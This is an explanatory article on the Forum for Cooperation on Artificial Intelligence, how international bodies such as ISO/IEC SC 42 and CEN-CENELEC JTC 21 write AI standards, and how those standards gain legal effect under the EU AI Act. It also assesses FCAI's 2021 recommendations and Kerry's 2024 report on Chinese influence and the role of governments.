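# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence and international AI standards

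## What the Forum is and how technical standards enter AI law

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a dialogue on AI policy between government officials and experts from companies, universities and civil society. The officials come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, founded FCAI in 2019 and have held its roundtables since early 2020. Brookings counts 29 roundtables up to March 2026, on subjects including generative AI and the electricity demand of data centres. FCAI has returned repeatedly to technical standards. Its progress report of October 2021 and a report of March 2024 both argued that countries with different AI laws can still work together if they rely on the same international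 standards.

Three people lead the forum today, two of whom previously worked in the US Department of Commerce, the federal department with the closest ties to standards work. Cameron Kerry of Brookings was the department's general counsel and acting secretary. Elham Tabassi came to Brookings from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that coordinates federal work on standards. She was NIST's chief AI advisor and led the creation of its AI Innovation Lab (Brookings, 2025). The third leader, Andrea Renda, is director of research at CEPS.

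FCAI cannot make rules. Its meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets officials speak more freely, but when an FCAI author reports what "participants" think, readers cannot tell whether the view came from a regulator or a software company. In *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry (2024) thanks several participants for reviewing his draft but does not name them. The report also discloses that Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which all have a commercial interest in what AI standards require, are donor members of CEPS.

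### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Under the definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the people who write it must reach consensus and a recognised body must approve it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The best-known standards are needed for a technology to work at all. Without IEEE 802.11, for example, a phone and a router from different makers could not share a Wi-Fi connection. AI standards have mostly come after the technology, as companies were already selling AI systems when committees began to agree on how to describe, manage and test them.

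Some AI standards only define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition matters when a law's scope depends on it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists it with three others in official use, and no two of the four match.

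ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. An organisation that adopts it must assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own procedures, and an auditor can certify the organisation against it. The certificate is evidence of how the organisation runs its AI work, but it does not show that the organisation's models are accurate.

Measuring accuracy requires a standard method, such as ISO/IEC 4213, which covers how to assess how well a machine-learning system sorts cases into classes. Its drafters are now extending it to recommendation and other tasks. But a method of measurement does not set an acceptable error rate. Two firms could follow the same method and report error rates of 2% and 20%, and a legislator, regulator or buyer would still have to decide which is good enough. Much of the difficulty of using standards in AI law comes from that decision, because how much error to accept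 in hiring or policing is a political question as well as a technical one.

### Who writes AI standards, and who votes

Most of the international work happens in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) agreed to set it up in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, so companies and governments do not vote in their own name. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) votes for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and the Standardization Administration of China for China.

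Individual experts write a working draft, and national bodies then comment on a committee draft. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text goes out as a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). The final draft needs the same level of approval. Each country works out its position in a domestic group called a mirror committee. India's national body, BIS, has one for AI called LITD 30. For SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, the equivalent US group is part of INCITS, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). A large American AI company therefore has to persuade its domestic group first, and doing so influences only one country's vote.

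SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members, which vote, and 16 observers, and the committee had published six standards. By July 2026 it had published 44 and had 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. These totals slightly overstate the number of standards because they include technical reports, which contain no requirements.

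ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, chairs it until the end of 2027. Leadership of the working groups is more evenly spread, with ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listing conveners from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. About 26 outside organisations hold the closest form of liaison status, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. They can read the committee's documents and contribute to its work, but cannot vote.

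Other standards bodies have different membership rules. The standards arm of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, opens some projects to individuals and others to companies, agencies and universities. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so its members are states, though companies and universities can join its study groups. In Europe, the relevant committee is JTC 21, which belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two regional bodies governed by national standards bodies. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more.

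Despite the "standards" in its name, NIST is not on this list. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. NIST consults widely on the text but makes the final decisions itself, without a vote of members. American agencies are one kind of stakeholder among many on standards committees, but in practice NIST has more influence than that suggests. Its staff contribute to well over a dozen SC 42 projects, and one staff member is the editor of a planned standard on reporting AI incidents. SC 42 members have also cited the framework in their own texts. NIST is also trying out "zero drafts", which it writes with public input and then gives to a standards body as a starting point.

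### The American, European and Chinese systems

Companies supply most of the drafters in all three systems. What differs is how far a government can start, steer or replace a text.

In the United States, private organisations lead the development of standards and the government takes part. Congress wrote a preference for this approach into law in 1995. Under Circular A-119, an instruction from the White House budget office, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-made ones unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. ANSI, a private non-profit, accredits the many specialised bodies that write the standards. A standard becomes law only when an agency puts it into a regulation. The Energy Department did this in 2023 with an ISO standard in its rules on testing commercial and industrial pumps.

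The EU professes the same principles of consensus and voluntary use, but a 2012 regulation lets the European Commission ask CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI to write a standard in support of a particular law. Kerry estimates that about a fifth of European standards begin this way; industry proposes the rest. But the standards the Commission requests have unusual legal weight, and they include the AI standards that matter most in Europe.

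The state supervises China's whole standards system. The Standardization Administration answers to a market regulator under the State Council, and ministries organise drafting in their own sectors. Standards are compulsory where they concern health, safety, state security or the environment; the rest are "recommended". The government's 2021 strategy gives the market a larger role and sets a target of aligning 85% of national standards with international ones. Kerry cites John Seaman of the French Institute of International Relations, who describes China as cooperating inside ISO while promoting its own standards through bilateral deals and the Belt and Road Initiative.

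All three are bound by the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), which requires members to base their technical rules for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. A country may depart from standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. The requirement covers only goods, but companies often sell AI as an online service. As Kerry points out, many governments apply the same approach more broadly, though for services they do so out of habit rather than obligation.

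### How a European standard gets legal effect

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that could endanger safety or that affect matters such as employment, credit and public benefits. The Act is deliberately general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Standards are supposed to supply the detail through a fixed process, which only EN 18286, a standard on quality management, has completed so far.

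1. Legislators write a requirement. Article 17 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system, and Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and related matters.
2. The Commission issues a standardisation request. It did so for AI in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and later replaced the request with one that matched the final law.
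3. JTC 21 drafts the text, and national bodies comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026.
4. The Commission reviews the result. It checks the substance against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and can decline to go further.
5. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. For EN 18286 this took an implementing decision, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026.
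6. From then on, whoever follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity. Authorities must start from the assumption that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The presumption is limited. EN 18286 helps with Article 17 but not if a provider's training data are poor, and an authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. The standard is also voluntary, so a provider may meet the law by other means if it can show that they work. Still, the presumption gives a private text a legal effect that ordinary guidance cannot have. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have a Code of Practice that the Commission presents as a comparable tool. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) stresses in its October 2026 update that the code gives them no presumption of conformity. The Commission has not yet requested standards for such models.

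The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, allow the two sides to develop a text together and vote on it in parallel, or the Europeans to adopt a finished international standard. The European version then has a number beginning "EN ISO/IEC". SC 42 has had a group for cooperation with JTC 21 since 2022, and ISO/IEC 42001 is already both an international and a European standard. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft on logging, has been following the same route. EN 18286 was instead drafted in Europe, and the standards editor Adam Leon Smith calls it "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. European adoption does not by itself give a standard legal effect. The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001, so following it creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

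If this route fails, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that it issues itself. It may do so when the Official Journal contains no suitable harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or produced a text that falls short of the request or deals inadequately with fundamental rights. A recital to the Act describes this power as an exceptional fallback. Common specifications also carry a presumption of conformity, but they put more pressure on providers than a standard does, because a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

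### A CV-screening tool in two markets

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the duties for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. The firm will carry out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector.

The firm can use EN 18286 for its quality management system. It sets up the procedures in the standard, keeps the records and declares conformity. If a national authority later reviews the file, it has to presume that the firm satisfies Article 17 unless it has evidence to the contrary.

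The Act also requires the firm to examine its data for bias, but JTC 21 is still drafting the standard on the subject. If the standard is unfinished when the duties begin, the firm must decide for itself which groups of applicants to compare, by what measure, and how large a gap to tolerate. It might borrow methods from an SC 42 specification on treating unwanted bias. An inspector may find that persuasive but does not have to, and an inspector in another member state may disagree. A large vendor can pay lawyers to manage this uncertainty, but a firm of ten people might stay out of the market because of it.

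In the United States, no federal statute attaches a comparable presumption to either document. Anti-discrimination law applies to the hiring decision regardless of which standard the vendor followed. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 matters when a customer asks for it in a contract, and Circular A-119 would give a federal agency buying the tool a reason to ask. Where no accepted standard exists, each customer writes its own questions, perhaps based on NIST's framework, and the firm answers each set separately.

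How much of its compliance work a firm can reuse across markets depends on where the European standard came from. If the EU had cited ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, the same procedures would have satisfied both European inspectors and American customers. With EN 18286, a firm that already follows the international standard gets a mapping between its existing system and the Act's obligations, a feature BSI advertises in *BS EN 18286:2026*. The firm must then fill the gaps that the mapping exposes.

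## 2019 to 2021: the first dialogues and the recommendations on standards

FCAI began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. In October 2021, after nine roundtables, five researchers from the two think tanks published a progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). Ten of its 15 recommendations concern regulation, four concern standards and one concerns joint research. The report drew on interviews with participants and on the first eight roundtables, according to Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*.

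The seven governments did not sign the report. Its authors called the recommendations preliminary and planned to consult FCAI's participants about them afterwards. At the launch, the British digital secretary, Nadine Dorries, called the report a "helpful step" without committing her government to any action. The authors favour standards written mainly by industry, and Brookings' donors at the time included Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US State Department.

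### The case for shared standards

Kerry and colleagues expected the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, to create demand for standards on risk management, data governance and technical documentation, because companies that followed them would be presumed to comply with the Act. Business customers would want standards too, since a bank that licenses a model, for example, needs an agreed way to describe what it is buying.

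If every country wrote different rules, developers might have to build a separate version of a model for each market, and small firms would suffer most. The paper gives the example of a product that combines Canadian language software, a Japanese algorithm for analysing video and a French tool for network analysis. Such a product is much easier to sell if one set of standards covers all its parts. To show the scale of the problem, the paper cites a 2018 OECD estimate that divergent regulation costs the financial industry about $780 billion a year. This figure is a poor guide to AI because finance was already heavily regulated, and shared standards could remove only part of the cost of different laws.

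Kerry and colleagues want committees to start by defining terms, classifying concepts, and establishing which features make an AI system trustworthy and how to measure them. Standards on how organisations should govern AI would come later, because their drafters need data and experience with systems in use. Some industries would also need their own standards. For self-driving cars, these would cover test methods, explanations of a car's decisions in traffic, and the ability of different AI systems to work together.

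A product can become a standard without a committee's vote when so many people use it that other companies adapt to it, as they did to Microsoft Windows in the 1990s. The paper suggested that this could happen with TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook for building machine-learning models, and that international committees might later adopt some of the resulting standards. It concluded that a country needs a strong AI industry to lead on standards. This is more convincing for engineering tools than for governance, since the popularity of PyTorch does not determine how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool.

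Kerry and colleagues feared that without effective international work, AI standards could split into one group centred on China and another centred on the West. Countries in the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for exporting internet infrastructure and e-commerce, might adopt Chinese standards along with the equipment. Chinese companies could then expand abroad under those standards while their home market stayed closed to foreigners. This was a forecast made in 2021 from China's industrial policy, and Kerry and colleagues did not name an AI standard that had already split. They also thought a global system was possible and did not say which outcome was likelier.

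### Recommendations 11 to 14

Recommendation 11 is a stepwise approach in which international committees would begin with terminology, reference architecture (a common description of a system's parts), risk management and management practices, and take up standards for particular applications as the technology matured. Governments do not control the order of this work, but Kerry and colleagues wanted them to fund universities and small companies to do the groundwork. They also proposed a database of all AI standards in development, national and international, but did not say who would run it. Officials could use the database to spot overlapping projects before competing standards were finished.

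**Recommendation 12** is about China. FCAI's governments would take the lead, with industry and others involved. They would first work out a shared view of the opportunities and problems that Chinese participation brings. They would then encourage China to take part in international committees, but also agree on "costs", which could include trade measures, for conduct meant to slow or stall the work.

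**Recommendation 13** was for trade negotiators to extend the TBT Agreement's rule on using international standards, which covers only goods, to services. They would do this first in agreements between a few countries and eventually in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Suppose a country regulates a CV-screening tool that a foreign firm sells as an online service. Under the existing rule, the country could ignore a relevant ISO standard, but under the extended rule it would have to base its regulation on that standard or show that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. Digital trade agreements between the US and Japan, between Australia and Singapore, and among Singapore, New Zealand and Chile already contained provisions on AI that negotiators could build on.

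The authors also suggested considering a link between participation in AI standards work and compliance with core WTO commitments. Making compliance a condition of entry could exclude the Chinese experts whom recommendation 12 would invite.

**Recommendation 14** called for governments to help fund the participation of academics and companies, including small ones, in standards bodies, and to fund meetings in FCAI countries and in poorer ones. It was meant to make standards-making more democratic, but it did not name consumer groups or trade unions among those to be funded, and it gave no budget. Taking part is expensive for a small firm. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) cites an estimate of $300,000 a year for one engineer who works on proposals and travels to meetings.

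In his 2024 report, Kerry counts six recommendations that "touched directly" on standards, but does not list them. Besides recommendations 11 to 14, he most likely means recommendation 1, that governments commit to considering international cooperation when they draft AI policies, and recommendation 3, that they agree on a common definition of AI. A table in the 2021 report groups these six under standards development, and Kerry describes his six in nearly the same words. The table also contains a second "recommendation 12", on information-sharing networks, which is not in the full list and looks like a leftover from a draft.

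### The evidence on China

Kerry and colleagues were less worried about China's conduct than many American officials were. Citing evidence they called anecdotal, they wrote that China had not managed to steer AI standards its way in ISO, IEC or IEEE, and that some Chinese participants had made useful contributions. They attributed this partly to the voting rules in ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote, so China gains no votes by sending more experts. IEEE is more open to such influence because individuals can join its working groups and pay a fee to vote, but they thought its respect for expertise had so far kept any one country from dominating.

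The voting rule cannot be the whole explanation. Feldgoise and Sheehan point out that the ITU's standards arm also gives each member state one vote, yet Kerry and colleagues themselves report that it lacks credibility on AI, partly because of perceived Chinese influence. Congress ordered a study of Chinese influence on international standards, which Exovera, the research arm of a defence contractor, carried out for NIST. The study, *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), found that China dominated the ITU through its many proposals and leadership posts, and that no country was as dominant in ISO.

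Leadership posts matter in ISO too, because the people who hold them can influence what a committee discusses and for how long, even though each country has one vote. The number of ISO committee secretariats held by China rose by 58% between 2011 and 2021, according to the US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comments on China’s Influence in International Standards Setting for Emerging Technologies*.

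Other accounts from 2021 are harsher. Thompson and Montgomery (2021), in *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies*, accuse China of coercing its companies into voting as a bloc and of paying those that propose standards. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) mentions reports that Chinese participants had to vote for proposals from the telecommunications company Huawei. Defense One (2021) quotes Liu Chuanzhi, the founder of the computer maker Lenovo, writing that Chinese companies "should be united". His words show that companies felt pressure to stick together, but not how often they voted against their own technical judgement.

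The evidence for subsidies is better. Exovera found that several levels of Chinese government pay for work on standards, with the highest rewards for international ones, and that officials measure success largely by counting posts, votes and standards. The US-China Business Council's *China in International Standards Setting* (2020) reports that one official goal was to take part in at least half of all drafting and revision work in recognised international bodies. In Marketplace's *The latest arena of US-China confrontation* (2021), one expert complains that Chinese delegates "flood the meetings", but the piece also cautions that making many proposals, as Huawei did for 5G, need not lead to many accepted standards.

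Feldgoise and Sheehan read the comments that 15 American business organisations, most of them industry associations, sent to NIST. Three alleged that Chinese participants influenced procedures unfairly, and only one described a specific incident. The US-China Business Council's *China's Participation in International Standards Setting* likewise treats reports of bloc voting and floods of proposals as anecdotes that do not necessarily amount to a trend. Companies that sell to China have a reason to soften their criticism, but they also stand to lose a great deal if votes are rigged, so their relative calm deserves some weight.

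The 2021 report's moderate view was reasonable, but it rested on a short record. SC 42 had published only six standards by the end of 2020, so there had been little for anyone to distort. The allegations about a specific company or technology usually concern Huawei or 5G. Exovera adds that international standards bodies disclose too little for outsiders to measure influence well.

### Mature technology and a legal deadline

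The stepwise approach would delay international talks until a technology reached some maturity. This delay is incompatible with a law that has a start date. Once the AI Act's duties applied, companies would need standards on risk management and data, however immature the technology was. Kerry and colleagues also allowed talks "where a regulatory environment is adopted", but this exception applies in the situation the stepwise approach was meant to avoid. If legislators regulate an immature technology, committees must either write standards with little data and few examples or leave the law without them. Kerry and colleagues recognise another risk of delay, which is that large companies will set de facto standards if committees are too slow.

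Starting with the easier subjects helps somewhat. A committee can agree on how a company should assign responsibilities and keep records before it agrees on how to measure bias. Europe's standards for the AI Act have appeared in roughly that order, but the Act imposes duties on both.

### Penalties and the politics of standards

Kerry and colleagues warn governments not to intensify geopolitical competition inside standards bodies, and also want them to penalise countries that use those bodies strategically. The two aims are compatible if the penalties are imposed outside the standards bodies, but someone must still decide which countries deserve them. A national body that keeps objecting to a draft may be stalling, or it may have found real flaws. Kerry and colleagues do not say how to tell the difference or who would decide. If trade ministries decided, delegates would have to consider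 the diplomatic consequences of every technical objection.

Trade measures can also hurt the countries that impose them. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist, which barred American companies from sharing non-public information with it. Many companies read this as a ban on standards work where Huawei was present and stopped attending those working groups, which weakened the American presence in them. The department later permitted some sharing, but ten of the 15 organisations in Feldgoise and Sheehan's review thought it had not gone far enough. The blacklisting was not a trial of recommendation 12, because Huawei's conduct in standards bodies was not the reason for it.

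Rules that bind every delegation equally would avoid singling out China. Kerry and colleagues see transparency and due process as protection against government pressure. Thompson and Montgomery would make former officials of any country wait for a set period before leading a standards body. American business was split on such reforms. Four of the 15 organisations wanted the US government to seek changes to the bodies' rules, and three opposed this, worrying that American intervention would damage the bodies' reputation for impartiality.

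## 2022 to March 2024: the report on the role of governments in standards bodies

Between October 2021 and May 2023, China, the European Commission and the White House each published a strategy on technical standards, and all three listed AI as a priority. In 2022 the Commission complained that "other actors" had become more assertive in international standards bodies, a description that fits China, though the Commission did not name it. The White House openly presented its strategy as a response to China's. Kerry wrote *Small Yards, Big Tents* (March 2024) out of concern that governments competing for influence would make standards bodies less useful. He thinks these bodies work because companies and researchers argue over technical merit and each government is mostly one participant among many.

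The title adapts a phrase from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who described US export controls as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Kerry wants governments to lead on standards in only a similarly small number of areas, and to help more people take part in the others.

### Interviews, a roundtable and a poll

Kerry read government policies and earlier research, interviewed officials and standards experts, and drew on an FCAI roundtable in June 2023. He does not say how many people he interviewed or whom they worked for.

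At another roundtable, on 17 October 2023, participants used an online polling tool to choose among six channels for international cooperation on AI. More than 40% put international AI standards first, well ahead of any other option. Kerry does not say how many people voted, so that share could represent only a few people.

Even a large turnout would have shown only what FCAI's invited guests preferred, and FCAI had been discussing standards with such guests since 2020. The vote was also about where cooperation was most needed. Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists the meetings, records a separate discussion of which initiatives looked most promising. The poll is fair evidence that participants cared about standards, but little evidence of whether standards would succeed.

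### How worried to be about China

Western governments spent years urging China to join international standards bodies instead of imposing its own standards. Kerry argues that they should not panic now that it has. His interviewees said that Chinese experts had made useful contributions, for example in 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks. They also said that weak proposals usually fail in committee and that the few that pass are little used in the market.

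He cites two outside sources in support. One is Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023). *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* relies on the same 15 business filings as their 2021 article, so the two articles are not independent evidence. It also draws on private conversations with American standards professionals, who described manipulation as the exception. But Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative, because companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or an excessive response in Washington.

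The other source is the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the US president. Kerry writes that it reported "no empirical evidence" that China or other governments had "comprehensively co-opted" the standards process. NSTAC's own claim was weaker. In a draft letter to the president, NSTAC (2022) wrote that the experts who briefed it had offered no such evidence, and Defense Daily quotes the same wording from the approved letter. A government could also influence many standards without taking over the whole system, and the letter was about communications technology in general.

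According to Exovera, Chinese editors worked on five of the 32 AI projects under way in SC 42 in 2022, including ISO/IEC 4213, the standard on measuring accuracy. They shared one of the five with an American editor. In the ITU, by contrast, 19 of the 28 AI projects begun between 2017 and 2020 had Chinese editors or supporters.

These figures fit Kerry's view that ISO and IEC are in reasonable shape, but project counts can understate or overstate a country's influence. A basic vocabulary may matter more than several specialised standards, and Huawei led the work on the big-data vocabulary that SC 42 took over. On the other hand, *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that American security officials misused such counts to make China look more influential than it was. CSIS's *The United States Needs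 a National Standards Strategy* gives a more alarming account, emphasising how much state money China has spent trying to lead on standards, including for AI, but that spending doesn't show how much China has achieved.

Kerry's last safeguard, the market, is weaker for the standards that matter most in Europe. Companies can ignore a bad voluntary standard if nothing depends on using it, but a company that wants the AI Act's presumption of conformity has to use the standard the Commission has cited, even if it is poor. The main protection against a poor standard is then the Commission's own review, and Kerry wants the Commission to use its powers sparingly.

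### National security and the Huawei precedent

In its 2023 strategy, the White House reaffirmed that private organisations should lead on standards but made an exception, describing the federal government as "uniquely suited to lead standards development on topics of national security". Kerry points out that "national security" and "lead" could mean almost anything. He would limit the exception to concrete needs, such as buying defence and government computer systems. Even there, he would have officials state their needs and work out the solution with industry. NIST's outside advisers heard similar concerns. In their slides, they described reactions to the strategy as supportive overall but recorded warnings of overreach.

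Kerry's main evidence is the 2019 blacklisting of Huawei, after which American companies withdrew from some standards meetings. The Commerce Department then issued a temporary licence for work with Huawei on 5G in certain standards bodies. He thinks this made matters worse, because a licence for some standards work implied that the rest might be illegal. A new rule in June 2020 was meant to clear this up, but experts told NSTAC two years later that they were still unsure what they could do. The committee asked for an exemption for all standards work that did not involve technology controlled on security grounds. The department widened its permission in September 2022, but FCAI participants told Kerry they still had doubts.

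This episode is the best-documented part of his case, and it shows how a security measure aimed at one company can keep a country's own engineers out of standards meetings for years. But the government was restricting exports, not drafting standards, so the episode does not show that officials would write bad standards.

### The European Commission's reach

In its 2022 strategy, the Commission proposed that only national standards bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area should decide on the standards it requests. The change was aimed at ETSI, where companies vote directly and large American and Chinese firms have influence. The Commission then left ETSI out of its request for AI standards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, had said that Europe must become a standard-maker and not just a standard-taker. Kerry replies that Europeans already hold most of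 the secretariats in ISO and IEC, and that building a new technology is the way to shape its standards.

He also warns that excluding foreign companies could deprive committees of the best technical knowledge. This is less convincing because he acknowledges that some of these companies sit on the committees that draft CEN and CENELEC standards, so they can still contribute what they know after losing a vote. His stronger point is that large firms have the staff and money to dominate long discussions wherever they are headquartered, so a rule based on nationality leaves most of the problem in place.

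Kerry's other objection concerns common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have let the Commission adopt them whenever it considered the relevant standards "insufficient" or saw a need to address particular safety or rights concerns. Standards committees would have known that the Commission could replace any text it disliked. The final Act allows common specifications only after specific failures, such as a missed deadline. The Commission had also planned a similar power for all sectors, but had not introduced the legislation by March 2024.

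Kerry welcomes the narrower version and at one point writes that the Commission can now reject a standard's content only over fundamental rights. But his own list of the conditions includes another ground, failure to comply with the Commission's request. The Commission writes that request, so it can gain a good deal of control over the result by making the request detailed.

### The request for AI standards

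The EU and the United States were meanwhile trying to coordinate through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), which they set up in 2021. Its senior officials met about every six months. Hamilton writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Transatlantic Leadership Network, that the two sides created a group on AI and promised to discuss how to measure whether systems are trustworthy.

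On 5 December 2022, the TTC met near Washington, issued a roadmap on AI, and set up expert groups on terminology, on international standards, and on monitoring and measuring risks. The same day, the Commission published a draft request for European AI standards. Kerry calls the timing "jarring" and adds that the Commission began this work long before legislators agreed on the Act the standards were meant to support.

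The Commission's final request, issued in May 2023, covered ten subjects. Five concern the AI system itself: its accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, and how people can oversee it. The other five concern the provider's work, which includes managing risks and quality, looking after data, keeping logs and assessing conformity. CEN and CENELEC missed the delivery deadline of 30 April 2025.

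The request was less of a snub than its timing suggests, because it allowed the Europeans to adopt ISO and IEC standards and recognised that international work could remove barriers to trade, though it also asked for standards that reflected "European values and specificities". There was also good reason to start early, since Sheehan and Feldgoise estimated that a standard takes 18 months to three years or more, and the request allowed 23 months for all ten subjects. Kerry would rather have taken longer and relied on international standards. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported soon after the Act's adoption in 2024 that drafting was slower than expected and that experts had struggled to agree even on the scope of new projects.

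In May 2023 the TTC published shared definitions of 65 AI terms and announced that it had mapped the standards projects each side took part in. It also began work on a code of conduct for AI developers, which led to the code the G7 adopted that October. None of these is a technical standard, but shared definitions make standards easier to write.

### What Kerry recommended

Kerry asks the most of the standards bodies. Most of them sell copies of their standards to cover their costs, so the public often cannot read standards that affect it. He suggests free read-only access to AI standards of public importance, or at least access for journalists, academics and non-profits. He also asks for fuller summaries and more information about who took part. For example, ISO advertises that SC 42 brings together stakeholders from 59 countries, and Kerry wants to know which interests they represent. He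 says standards bodies should seek out groups that rarely attend and pass on their views. He proposes exploring a new American organisation to represent consumers and small firms, possibly with a vote on final texts.

Most of Kerry's advice to governments is for the United States. He recommends that Congress give NIST, with which he discloses he worked closely when he was at the Commerce Department, roughly the 29% budget increase that the administration had requested, worth $358.5 million. He also wants Congress to fund a planned programme of grants for participation in international standards work. Because managers are reluctant to release engineers from projects that earn money sooner, he would let companies claim research tax credits for such work, as ITIF (2021) had already proposed. He wants higher-ranking officials to coordinate standards policy in each agency, and a new advisory committee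 of executives and scientists with security clearances. That committee could conflict with the openness he asks for elsewhere, since the public would probably not see much of its advice.

He puts ISO and IEC first for cooperation between like-minded governments. Their standards are recognized under WTO rules, and CEN and CENELEC have agreements for adopting them. He thinks governments should also follow the IEEE and industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, where developers of advanced AI compare safety practices. He proposes the TTC's work on terms and risk assessment as a template for the G7. He wants the G7's work to be more open, because companies and civil society had complained that they could not find out what the TTC's working groups were doing.

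If several governments agree on priorities before a committee meets, other members may see them as a bloc, which is what critics accuse China of forming. Kerry does not resolve this difficulty. He mentions "subtle boundaries" on what governments should do but does not say where they are.

He also repeats FCAI's 2021 proposal to extend the TBT Agreement from goods to services. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China can abuse the existing rule by taking a domestic standard through the ITU, where safeguards are weak, and then requiring it at home as an "international" standard, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage. Extending the rule to services would allow the same tactic there unless negotiators also set conditions for which standards count as international.

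Kerry's most practical suggestion may be about how to measure success, which neither the American nor the European strategy defines. He would judge it by the standards that bodies publish, especially those that several jurisdictions can adopt, and give little weight to meeting attendance.

### Do international standards cover what the AI Act needs?

Kerry's case for relying on ISO and IEC depends on their standards being close to what European law requires. He quotes Hans Micklitz, a legal scholar writing for the European consumer organisation BEUC, who found that the subjects in the Commission's request "greatly overlap" with ISO, IEC and IEEE work. However, standards on the same subject can have different requirements.

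The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* compared the standards with the Act's requirements and found that the international ones "already partially cover" them. European committees planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with their own standards. Kerry cites this analysis when he mentions gaps on fundamental rights and health, but argues that these areas also need reliable methods and measurements, which international committees can supply.

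ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard, and managing risk is only one part of what it covers. Kerry wrongly calls it the first risk management standard, and an appendix to his report wrongly calls it the first conformity assessment standard. ISO and IEC had already published separate guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, earlier in 2023.

The AI Act has separate articles on risk management and quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully match either. The European Commission accepts that the standard helps an organisation set up a management system, but finds that its goals and definitions do not fit the Act's quality management system. JTC 21 therefore began a European standard on quality management, which became EN 18286.

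Part of the mismatch is that the Act and ISO define "risk" differently. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually the organisation's own. A biased ranking from the CV-screening tool could expose the firm selling it to lawsuits and lost customers, while the harm to a rejected applicant is a lost job. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an organisation to assess the consequences of its systems for individuals and society, but the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Act, a regulator can disagree with that decision.

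JTC 21 reached a similar judgement on other subjects. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". Kerry's claim is better supported for logging, where the two sides have worked on the same text. He suggests that ISO and IEC could widen their work to cover rights, but their members include countries with very different views of what those rights are.

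### Should industry-led bodies decide questions of rights?

Critics have long argued that private interests dominate standards bodies and that democratic oversight is missing. Kerry cites *The New Global Rulers*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, for this view. The objection is more serious for AI than for Wi-Fi, because an AI standard can affect who gets a job or a loan.

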